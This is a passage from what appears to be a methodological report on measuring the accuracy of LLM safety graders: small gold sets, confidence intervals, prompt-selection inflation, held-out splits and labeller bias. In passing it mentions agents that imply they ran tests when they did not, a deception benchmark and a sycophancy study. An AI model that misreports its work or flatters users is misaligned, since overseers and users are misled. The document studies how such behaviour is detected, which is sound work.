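The value of ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for models' scores on two benchmarks and found about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software repository. At those values, 20 transcripts in groups of five would be worth about 5 and 17 independent ones, respectively. In the maths benchmark, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when the problems came from only ten templates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.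 None of these figures describes a grader's errors. Variants of one scenario seem closer to maths templates than to repositories, but that is an untested guess.

A team with four scenarios cannot estimate ρ from its own gold set. The standard remedy is to bootstrap whole groups instead of single items, but Qiu found that this method is unreliable when there are few groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one repository. Qiu's alternative is to use a value of ρ from earlier results on similar material. An even simpler option is to label one transcript from each of twenty scenarios instead of five from each of four.

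A formula from Miller shows why repeated runs of the grader are no substitute for more transcripts. It splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

Variance = (variation between items + variation between runs / K) / n

Here, n is the number of items and K is the number of runs on each. More runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where item difficulty is evenly spread, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. A grader as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4 varies so little between runs that adding more would hardly reduce the variance.

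Ten runs on 20 unsafe transcripts produce 200 verdicts, but the sample is still only 20 transcripts. If 180 of the verdicts were correct, a team that put 180 out of 200 into the Wilson formula would get a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.97 for 18 out of 20.

### Bloom's correlation of 0.86

Correlations such as Bloom's need a different formula. The usual method converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetric, and uses a standard error of √(1.06/(n − 3)). The factor 1.06 is a common adjustment for Spearman correlations, which use ranks. For r = 0.86 and n = 40, the converted value is 1.293 and the standard error is 0.169. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives about 0.74 to 0.93. This interval is approximate and treats the 40 transcripts as independent, although they cover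 only 12 behaviours.

The same calculation for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a range of about 0.57 to 0.86 around its correlation of 0.75. The two models' ranges overlap, but this doesn't establish that the difference between them is just noise, because both models graded the same 40 transcripts. If a few confusing transcripts lowered both correlations, the effect largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Miller makes the same point about comparing two models on the same questions, and recommends working with the difference on each question.

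Whether the gap between 0.86 and 0.75 could be due to chance depends on how closely the two models' scores correlated with each other, which Bloom does not report. Under a standard test for two correlations that share a set of human labels, the gap would be within the range of chance if the models' scores correlated at 0.7, but well outside it if they correlated at 0.9. Gupta and colleagues found that these two models agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so the gap may well be real, but checking this would require the scores on each transcript.

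Bloom's developers also had 11 candidate graders, which makes 55 pairs, and some pairs will differ noticeably by luck alone. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that a ranking needs both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons. Forty transcripts are enough to separate the best of the 11 graders from the worst, but probably not to rank all of them.

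### How many unsafe examples a check needs

A team can work out the size of its gold set before labelling anything. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, explain the formula that medical researchers use:

Number of positives = z² × S(1 − S) / L²

The number of unsafe transcripts needed is 3.84 × S(1 − S) / L², where S is the sensitivity the team expects and L is the margin of error it will accept on either side. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 transcripts. For a margin of 10 points, it is about 35. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

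If the team labels randomly chosen transcripts, it has to divide the number of unsafe transcripts it needs by their prevalence. If one transcript in ten is unsafe, finding 138 positives takes about 1,380 transcripts, and finding 35 takes about 350. If one in a hundred is unsafe, those numbers rise to about 13,800 and 3,500. Estimating specificity takes far fewer labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a test for respiratory infections, applied the formula with a prevalence of 10% and a 5-point margin. The required sample was 1,383 participants for a sensitivity of 90%, but only 82 for a specificity of 95%.

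The formula slightly underestimates the number of positives needed, because it relies on the same symmetric interval that fails for 18 out of 20. With 35 positives and an observed sensitivity of 0.90, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96, so the true sensitivity could be 14 points lower than observed, instead of 10. Published tables for medical tests sometimes give slightly higher numbers. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, guidance on tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, specifies 158 positives where the formula gives 138.

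Medical researchers do not always do this calculation either. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey in which only one of 40 studies of diagnostic tests in leading eye journals reported calculating its sample size in advance. For language-model graders, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, found very little guidance on how many human ratings to collect. Kim proposes collecting more human ratings on the kinds of material where the model's ratings are harder to predict.

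### What twenty examples are good for

A small gold set is still useful for screening new prompts. Labelling 138 unsafe transcripts to test a new prompt would be a waste of time, since the first twenty may show that the prompt is hopeless.

Suppose the team wants a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and decides to reject any grader that misses five or more of 20 unsafe transcripts. The binomial distribution gives the chance of rejection for graders of different quality:

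| True sensitivity | Chance that the team rejects the grader |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 37% |
| 0.70 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 99% |

This works well as a filter for bad graders, because the team rarely rejects a good one and nearly always catches one that misses 40% of cases. But most graders with a sensitivity of 0.80 also pass, so passing shows little more than that a grader is worth testing on a larger set.

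Small trials are also good for finding unexpected faults. A fault that affects 15% of transcripts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 20 transcripts, and one that affects 5% has a 64% chance. One such trial revealed the refusal grader's tendency to continue the evaluation.

Medical researchers use small samples in much the same way. Carter and Woolson describe a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a new protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. They accept the lower confidence because a proper trial will follow, and a mistake at this stage would waste only some further research. A small gold set can also help to plan a larger one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each label, then using the error rates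 to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two labels.

The argument for small sets does not extend to certifying a grader. A grader that catches all 20 unsafe transcripts could still have a true sensitivity as low as 0.86, the 95% lower confidence bound when there are no misses. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is above 0.90, the team would need 29 unsafe transcripts and no misses. A grader that truly catches 95% of cases would pass that test only 23% of the time.

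## How choosing the best prompt on the gold set inflates its score

The intervals in the previous section assume that the team chose its prompt before seeing any scores. In practice, a team usually tries several prompts and keeps the one that scores highest on the gold set. The reported score then tends to be too high, even if everyone acts in good faith, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the psychologist Edward Cureton demonstrated it on a mock test in 1950.

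### Why the top score is partly luck

Suppose the team writes ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. On 50 transcripts, the standard error of accuracy is √(0.80 × 0.20/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so some prompts will probably score below 0.75 and others above 0.85. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best score will therefore overstate that prompt's true accuracy by about 1.54 standard errors, or 8.7 points. The team would see a score of nearly 0.89 for a prompt that is no better than the other nine.

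Real prompts do not err independently. Ten wordings of one rubric, run on the same transcripts, will get many of the same hard cases wrong. If the gold set happens to contain easy transcripts, all ten scores rise together, which does not help any one prompt to win. Only the luck that differs between prompts affects the choice. If the errors in any two prompts' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

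Selection inflation = κ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where SE is the standard error of one prompt's score and κ is the average height of the largest of several draws from a standard bell curve (0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten). With a correlation of 0.7, the ten prompts' inflation falls from 8.7 points to about 4.8.

| Equally good prompts compared | 50 transcripts, independent errors | 50 transcripts, correlation 0.7 | 200 transcripts, correlation 0.7 |
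|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts. Going from ten prompts to fifty raises it by less than 50%, while quadrupling the gold set halves it. F1 is inflated in much the same way. In the running example, the F1 of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05. If it came from the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts whose scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 0.04 of it would be selection inflation.

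Prompts usually do differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard error that remains after removing the shared luck, SE × √(1 − ρ). Rewritten for scores, the formula is

Selection inflation = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

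The winner's true advantage over the average prompt is the same expression with s² instead of e² in the numerator. In the example, e is 3.1 points. If s, the standard deviation of the true accuracies, is 3 points, the winner of ten will on average score 6.6 points above the average prompt, of which 3.2 points are real and 3.4 are inflation. If s is 6 points, the real advantage is 8.2 points and the inflation is 2.2. Inflation is worst when the prompts hardly differ in true accuracy, which is common late in development, after the team has fixed the obvious faults.

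### Which choices count as candidates

A team that says it tried three prompts may have compared far more than three graders. Teams often pick the model that runs the prompt by its agreement with the labels, as *SWE-DeceptionBench* did with three candidates. They can also vary the wording of the rubric, the threshold for a grader that scores from 1 to 10, the number of times the grader runs, the rule for combining its verdicts, and whether to drop "unclear" transcripts.

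Three models, three thresholds, two wordings and two rules for unclear transcripts make 36 combinations. For 36 equally good candidates on 50 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.7 between their scores, the formula gives an inflation of about 6.6 points. The true figure would probably be lower, since two graders that differ only in their threshold agree on nearly every transcript.

A choice adds to the inflation only if the scores influenced it. A team that sets the threshold at 7 before looking at any results has only one candidate threshold. Similarly, Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because it is open-weight, not because of its one-example lead. But even if a team runs only one version, the thresholds it never tried count as candidates if it would have changed the threshold after a bad result.

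### Editing a prompt after reading its errors

Most teams revise their prompt as they go rather than choosing from a finished list. They read the transcripts that the grader got wrong, change the prompt and run it again, as Dubois and colleagues did with the refusal grader. Each version depends on the errors in the one before, so different transcripts would have led the team to write different prompts. Even if the team wrote only five versions, the number of candidates in the formula would have to include every prompt it might have written.

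Editing a prompt can also raise its score in a way that choosing from a list cannot. Suppose the grader wrongly flags a gold-set transcript in which the agent says "tests should pass now". If the team adds to the prompt that predictions about tests are not claims to have run them, the edit will probably help on new transcripts too. If the team instead adds that messages mentioning a particular test framework are usually honest, the edit may fix the same transcript, raising the gold-set score by the same amount, but make the grader worse on other transcripts.

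Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give an example in which a model rated how specific a student's study goal was, from 0 to 2, in each of ten conversations. With the first prompt, its ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 against the expert labels (alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance). The model's rating matched the label in three conversations and was one point too high in the other seven. Its explanations showed that one cause was that it also gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities in the rubric. After several rounds of editing the prompt, alpha reached 0.894.

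Much of this improvement must be real, because seven errors in the same direction with an identifiable cause are unlikely to be luck. But 0.894 is still a poor estimate of how the prompt would do on other conversations. If the labels stayed the same, it corresponds to nine matches out of ten and one rating that is off by a point. Nine matches out of ten give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.60 to 0.98 even for a prompt that nobody had edited, and this one was edited until it did well on these ten conversations. Fang and colleagues use the example to teach prompt editing and explain in the same guide that the resulting score is too optimistic to report.

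### How large the inflation was in experiments

Hu and Tang measured selection inflation directly by automating the cycle of editing and choosing. In each round of their experiments, a language model receives its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores the new versions on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. After 20 rounds, the program has scored as many as 80 versions on the same few items. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's score on the selection set with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

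The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving grade-school math problems. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and repeated each combination eight times. They drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

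| Task and model | Inflation with 16 items | With 64 | With 256 | True gain with 16 items | True gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5B | 17.3 points | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 points | 24.2 |
| Question types, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

When the selection set had only 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance for bank messages (p = 0.058). For bank messages with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the runs, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

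These runs began with a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. A follow-up experiment is more relevant to a team polishing a decent rubric. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue. In the four planned runs on each task, selecting on 16 items produced apparent gains of 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

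Hu and Tang found the same problem in two existing programs for improving prompts. One of them, GEPA, rewrites a prompt after examining its failures, scores each version on the same validation set, and returns the version with the best score. With 16 validation items, it showed a gain of 38.8 points on question types when the true gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on bank messages when the true gain was 1.2. In mathematics, it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 validation items, the apparent and true gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results are accuracies on separate test sets, so this problem doesn't cast doubt on them, but it does affect anyone who runs GEPA and reports the score it displays.

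The other program, MIPROv2, writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and searches among them. Its inflation was smaller. On bank messages with 16 validation items, its prompts appeared to gain 5 points but were 1.6 points worse than the original, an overstatement of 6.6 points. With five runs, the difference between this and the 256-item result could be chance. MIPROv2 tried only 16 instructions, whereas GEPA with 16 validation items had a pool of 91 programs by the end of its longer runs.

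Hu and Tang tried to prevent the inflation with three stricter rules for accepting changes, but none produced better instructions than keeping the highest scorer. The first was a standard significance test, which with 16 items was so strict that it accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs and gave up most of the available improvement on question types. The second chose the best version on half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third set a threshold based on how often rewrites had helped in a pilot study. They also tried shrinking each apparent gain by the share that was probably noise. This nearly removed the bias on average, but in individual settings with 16 items the corrected gain was still wrong by between −8.5 and +5.8 points. The correction could not account for error that all the candidates shared, which built up as the program reused the items.

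A simpler method, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, worked better. It removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the 16-item search had already used. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

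All of these tasks were classification or mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. None involved agents' transcripts, so applying the results to safety graders is an inference. The direction of the effect should carry over, since it follows from arithmetic, but the size may not. A grader usually chooses between two labels instead of 50 or 77, its gold set may contain few unsafe examples, and a person who makes five careful edits does not search as widely as a program that tries 80 rewrites.

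### Two cases involving graders

Few studies of graders report enough to estimate selection inflation, but *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. The benchmark tests models for use in education, including whether they safely redirect a student's harmful request. Three experts independently labelled 300 responses. *ELBench* then compared five models as graders, using the same prompts, and chose Qwen3.6 because it agreed most with the experts. Its average kappa was 0.825, and the runner-up, Kimi-2.6, scored 0.798. The paper cites the 0.825, measured on the same 300 responses used to choose the grader, as evidence that Qwen3.6 agrees with the experts about as closely as they agree with one another (0.856).

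The inflation here is probably small. Treating kappa like a correlation gives a standard error of roughly 0.02. With five equally good candidates, the formula then gives an inflation of about 0.02 if their errors are independent and 0.01 if they correlate at 0.7. Qwen3.6 also came first on each of the three kinds of response, which would be less likely if it had come first overall by luck. Jiang and colleagues made the same procedural mistake as a team that picks from ten prompts on 50 transcripts, but using 300 examples and a short list of candidates kept the inflation small.

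RAND's result is worse, and its cause is less certain. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used MIPROv2 to rewrite grader prompts until they did well on synthetic examples, then compared them with plain rubrics on responses that people had labelled. One of the four test sets was HarmBench, a collection of responses to harmful requests, with human labels that they combined into a scale from 0 to 3. On this set, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 0.098 of the full scale (about 0.3 points) with the plain rubric to 0.469 (about 1.4 points) with the optimised prompt. The other four models' errors also rose, but only by 0.002 to 0.033 of the scale.

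Overfitting to the synthetic examples may not be the only cause. Dev and colleagues note that those examples probably did not closely resemble the real responses, and their experiment can't separate the two problems. Either way, a team that checked the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt only on the examples used to optimise it would not have known that a plain rubric was far better.

### A good choice with an inflated score

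Choosing the prompt with the highest score is usually right, because that prompt is the most likely to be best if the team knows nothing else about its prompts. Hu and Tang's experiments support this choice up to a point. On question types, GEPA with 16 validation items found a prompt that was truly 19.2 points better than the original. The improvement was worth having, even though GEPA's own score overstated it by a factor of two.

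Small selection sets also lead to some bad choices. In the main study's runs with 16 items, the program that kept every higher-scoring rewrite accepted 69, and 19 of those lowered held-out accuracy. Most of its decisions were still good.

A team choosing between two prompts only needs to know which is better, so inflation in the winner's score does no harm. But to publish a rate of unsafe behaviour, the team needs to know how often the chosen grader is wrong, and a reader who sees "F1 = 0.90 against our labels" will take it as a measure of that. The team can keep the winning prompt, provided that it estimates the prompt's accuracy in some other way.

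### Splitting the labels into three parts

The usual remedy is to score the chosen prompt on labels that played no part in choosing it. Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled examples into three parts before starting:

1. Explore, with 10–20% of the labels. The team reads errors and edits prompts as freely as it likes.
2. Select, with 40–60%. The team fixes a list of candidates, scores them all on the same examples and picks the best. It makes no further changes after seeing these results.
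3. Evaluate, with 20–30%. The team scores the chosen prompt on this held-out test set and reports the result.

The procedure removes selection inflation completely if the team follows it and the three parts are truly separate. The team has to put all variants of a scenario in the same part. Otherwise, an edit that fixes one variant in the first part may also fix its near-copy in the test set.

Splitting the gold set this way leaves a much smaller test. The team with 50 transcripts, 20 of them unsafe, would have about 8 for exploring, 30 for selecting and 12 for evaluating, and only about five of those 12 would be unsafe. If the grader caught all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

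With so few labels, an unbiased score from new transcripts can be less accurate than the inflated one. The score of the best of ten equally good prompts on 50 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.7, has a typical error of about 7 points, including both inflation and chance. The score of a single prompt on 12 new transcripts has a typical error of 11.5 points. The test set would need about 33 transcripts to match the inflated score's accuracy. Hu and Tang's results show the same trade-off. When the selection set had 256 items, the apparent gain had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an unbiased check on 64 new items.

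This is a reason to label more transcripts, not to report the inflated score. The score on the 12 new transcripts is as likely to be too low as too high, and an ordinary confidence interval describes that error correctly. Choosing the best prompt pushes the gold-set score upward, so an ordinary interval around it is centred too high. A team with only 50 labels would do better to use them all for development, describe the result as a development score, and label a new set for the test.

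### Cross-validation and repeated splits

Cross-validation lets a team use each label for both training and testing. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the team divides the gold set into five equal groups, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been used for testing. With a fixed prompt, the average accuracy over the five groups is the same as the accuracy on the whole set, because the prompt gives the same verdict on a transcript whichever group is being tested.

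Nested cross-validation also repeats the choice of prompt. The team picks the best of its ten prompts on 40 transcripts, scores that prompt on the other 10, and does this five times, holding out a different 10 each time. The average score estimates how well the team's selection method performs, and each chosen prompt is scored only on transcripts that weren't used to choose it. If the team already has all ten prompts' verdicts on all 50 transcripts, it needs no extra labels or grader runs.

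Fang and colleagues warn that nested cross-validation helps less with prompts than with models that researchers retrain on each group. Different groups may also select different prompts, so the average score doesn't describe the one prompt the team will use. The method works only if the team wrote the candidate prompts without seeing the gold labels, because someone who edited a prompt after reading all 50 transcripts can't set aside what they learned from the ten held out for testing. An automatic optimiser can avoid this by starting again for each group, but it must then run five times.

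*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version, SIREN, designed for evaluations that follow an automatic prompt search. The search must first finish and leave a fixed shortlist. SIREN then takes a separate pool of labelled items and randomly splits it in half, ten times in the paper's experiments. In each split, one half sets the weight of each shortlisted prompt, and the other half measures the weighted average performance. The final estimate is the average over the splits. SIREN's interval accounts for chance variation in both the items that measure performance and the items that set the weights.

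Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models. They used 100,000 random splits to calculate a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule. The best prompt's reported score exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

The comparison favours SIREN more than it should. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, SIREN's smooth weighting formula gives a prompt that scores 0.9 only about 22% more weight than one that scores 0.7. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average performance of the shortlist, while a team would deploy the winner, which may truly be better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these are different targets. When they compared each method with performance on fresh data under its own rule, the average error was 0.22 points for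 reporting the winner and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the earlier gap seems to have come from the difference in targets, not from selection inflation.

SIREN would be closer to what teams do if it were set to give nearly all the weight to the highest scorer, but its guarantees rely on weights that change smoothly. In a simulation with near-ties, intervals for a rule that always took the top scorer contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with about 94% to 96% for the smooth rule. The guarantees also rely on a fixed shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. For a team with 50 labels, a bigger obstacle is that SIREN requires a separate pool, and a team that has one can just score its chosen prompt there once.

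### Widening the interval instead

Another approach keeps all the labels together and reports a wider interval. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe one such method, the zoom correction. It builds on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all the candidates. If the intervals for all ten prompts are correct together 95% of the time, the interval for the winner is correct at least that often, whichever prompt wins. This holds however strongly the prompts' errors correlate.

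The Bonferroni correction is wasteful when some candidates never had a realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction spends less of the error allowance on them. Its simplest version works as follows for the lower end of the interval:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates.
2. Find the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by no more than four times the margin, stop and use that margin.
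3. Otherwise, remove that candidate, subtract a small amount from the error allowance for doing so, and recalculate the margin for those that remain.

The upper end of the interval uses a similar procedure with a threshold of two margins. If the winning prompt is far ahead of the others, the interval approaches an ordinary one.

On 50 transcripts, the zoom correction rarely excludes any prompts. The example's standard error of 5.7 points gives an ordinary margin of 11 points and a Bonferroni margin of 16 points for ten prompts. A prompt would have to trail the winner by more than 64 points before the correction excluded it from the calculation of the interval's lower end. For ten plausible prompts, the zoom correction is therefore the same as Bonferroni, and a winning accuracy of 0.88 has an interval of 0.72 to 1.00 instead of the ordinary 0.77 to 0.99. On 1,000 transcripts, the threshold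 for the lower end would fall to about 14 points, and the correction would start to exclude weak prompts.

The correction takes only arithmetic, and a wide interval may be all that 50 labels can justify. A team that knows how its prompts' errors correlate can use that information to narrow the interval. However, the team must have kept the scores of every candidate prompt, including those it abandoned early, and the list of candidates must not depend on the labels. If the team developed prompts by reading the errors on the gold set, there is no complete list to correct for. The correction also doesn't change the headline score, so a team that reports 0.88 with a wider interval is still reporting a score that is probably too high.

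### How often a team can use the same test set

A held-out test set stops being held out as soon as its results influence the prompt. Suppose the team scores its final prompt on new labels, gets an F1 of 0.78, edits the prompt and scores it again on the same labels. The second score has the same problem as the score on the original gold set, because the team would have stopped if the first had been better.

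In Hu and Tang's runs, inflation grew with reuse of the test set. With 16 items, the current instruction's inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds four to ten and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, it rose from 0.0 to 1.7 points. Most of the inflation with 16 items appeared in the first three rounds, so a team cannot assume that reusing a small test set two or three times is harmless.

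The safest rule is to score the test set once. If the team edits the prompt again after seeing the result, it should add that test set to the development data and label a new one. A team that can't afford repeated labeling can instead limit what it learns from each attempt. Someone outside the team could keep the labels and reveal only whether a prompt passed a standard fixed in advance, such as a lower confidence bound above 0.80. The team would edit using only its development data, stop at the first pass and make no more than five attempts.

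Under those conditions, the number of candidates is known again. Before trying its next prompt, the team can learn only that the last one failed, so at most five prompts can reach the test. A Bonferroni correction for five candidates then keeps the chance of error at 5%, with intervals about 31% wider than ordinary ones. If the team also reads the transcripts behind a failed attempt, the correction no longer works, and the next test needs new labels.

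## When the people who built the grader also write the labels

A held-out test set removes the inflation caused by prompt selection, but the score still measures only how well the grader agrees with the labels, which can be wrong. In many published checks, the people who wrote the labels had also worked on the grader, so the grader and the labels may agree for reasons other than both being right.

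Labels can depend on the grader in four ways. The labeller may have written the rubric, may know which model produced a transcript or what result the study expects, may have seen the grader's verdict, or may have changed labels after comparing them with the grader's. These don't all shift measured agreement in the same direction.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose a grader is right on 90% of transcripts and the labels are also right on 90%. With only two possible labels, the grader and the labels agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of transcripts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If their errors fall on the same transcripts, they agree on 100%, even though the grader is no more accurate.

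In general,

Agreement = 1 − g − h + 2c

where g is the grader's error rate, h is the labels' error rate and c is the share of transcripts that both get wrong. The grader's true accuracy is 1 − g, so agreement understates it when c is less than half of h and overstates it when c is more than half. The score is therefore too high if the grader also errs on more than half of the transcripts that the labeller got wrong.

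In the running example, the grader disagreed with the team on four of 50 transcripts. If all four were labelling slips and the other labels were correct, the grader made no mistakes and its true F1 is 1.00, not 0.90. But suppose the team wrote its rubric with explicit claims in mind, such as "I ran the tests". Suppose also that the team and the grader both called 28 transcripts safe, and that in five of these the agent only implied that it had run the tests. Someone who counts implied claims would find 25 unsafe transcripts, of which the grader caught 18. The grader's sensitivity would then be 0.72 and its F1 0.80, but the team's confusion matrix would still give 0.90 for both.

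Adding labellers reduces careless mistakes in the labels. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority label is right 97% of the time. A 90% accurate grader would then agree with the labels 88% of the time, up from 82% with one labeller. But if all three people learned the definition from the same rubric, they may all mislabel the implied claims.

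### Labellers who wrote the rubric

People who wrote a rubric know things about the behaviour that they never wrote down. When they use this knowledge to label, their agreement with the grader falls, because the grader has only the prompt. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 models. They did not discuss difficult cases with each other, because the models would have had no access to any understanding they reached that way.

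Gaps in the written definition have the opposite effect, as with the implied claims. Running the grader on a different model may not expose such a gap. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that a rubric's content affects a grader's strictness more than the model does, so two models given the same lenient rubric may both be too lenient.

The most direct test would compare how often a grader agrees with the people who built it and how often it agrees with equally careful outsiders. Few such comparisons exist for safety content, and the closest ones come from other subjects. For three of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues could compare their labels with those of the original researchers' coders, and they disagreed with those coders no more than they disagreed with each other. They also recruited five specialists, who each labelled 20 texts. On the texts where the models agreed most,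 agreement was 93% among the specialists, 93% among the team, and 90% between the two groups. On the texts that divided the models, agreement within each group fell to 60%. The ambiguity of the texts seems to have affected agreement much more than who labelled them.

Less reassuringly, the models agreed with the authors 96% of the time on the clear texts, but with the specialists 90% of the time. The authors had drafted the instructions with GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so they and the models may have interpreted them the same way. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were so few texts.

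*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) compares its own authors with an outsider more directly. The audit tests whether a chatbot gives different advice to users with different names. To check its two graders, four authors and one outsider rated 198 answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings per answer. For how technical the answers were, the average Spearman correlation was 0.35 between pairs of raters that included the outsider and 0.28 between pairs of authors. For helpfulness, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.12. Abeliuk and colleagues report no evidence that the authors' involvement inflated agreement.

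This is some evidence that the authors did not share a private understanding of the scales. The evidence is weak, because every author-outsider pair includes the same outsider and the correlations are low for everyone. It also compares only people, so it can't show whether the automated graders agreed more closely with the authors than with the outsider.

### Labellers who know which model they are reading

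A labeller who expects a new model to be safer than its predecessor may label its borderline transcripts as safe. If the grader has no information about which model wrote them, its own errors will be unrelated to the labeller's, so the labeller's errors will lower agreement and make the grader look too harsh on the new model. The team may then edit the prompt to pass the same borderline cases, which builds the team's expectation into the grader. If the transcripts include the model's name, the grader and the labeller may both be too lenient on the new model from the start, and agreement will stay high even though the comparison between the models is biased.

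Knowing the hypothesis can also raise agreement directly. A labeller who hopes to show that the grader works may decide an unclear case by guessing the grader's label.

Hiding model names and shuffling transcripts takes very little effort, and it should be done for the grader too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more sycophantic when given a profile of the user. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They did not tell the grader which experimental condition a response came from. A grader that is generally too strict would then be too strict in every condition, and much of the error would cancel out in comparisons. The researchers note that the conversation itself can still influence the grader differently in different conditions.

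### Labellers who have seen the verdict

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured what happens when labellers see a model's answer first. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community discussions. In the main experiment, workers chose which of 20 themes applied to 200 quotes, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

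GPT-4's answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from workers who saw no suggestions, but the same answers had an F1 of 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw Llama's suggestions. The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be. The theme of people basing their vaccine decisions on data appeared in four quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. A safety team that shows its labellers the grader's verdicts could therefore misjudge both the grader's accuracy and how common unsafe behaviour is.

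Seeing a model's suggestions can sway experts' labels too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. The model's precision averaged 44% against labels the experts wrote unaided and 71% against labels they wrote after seeing its suggestions. Its recall rose from 58% to 80%. The suggestions are tempting to use because the experts worked more than twice as fast with them.

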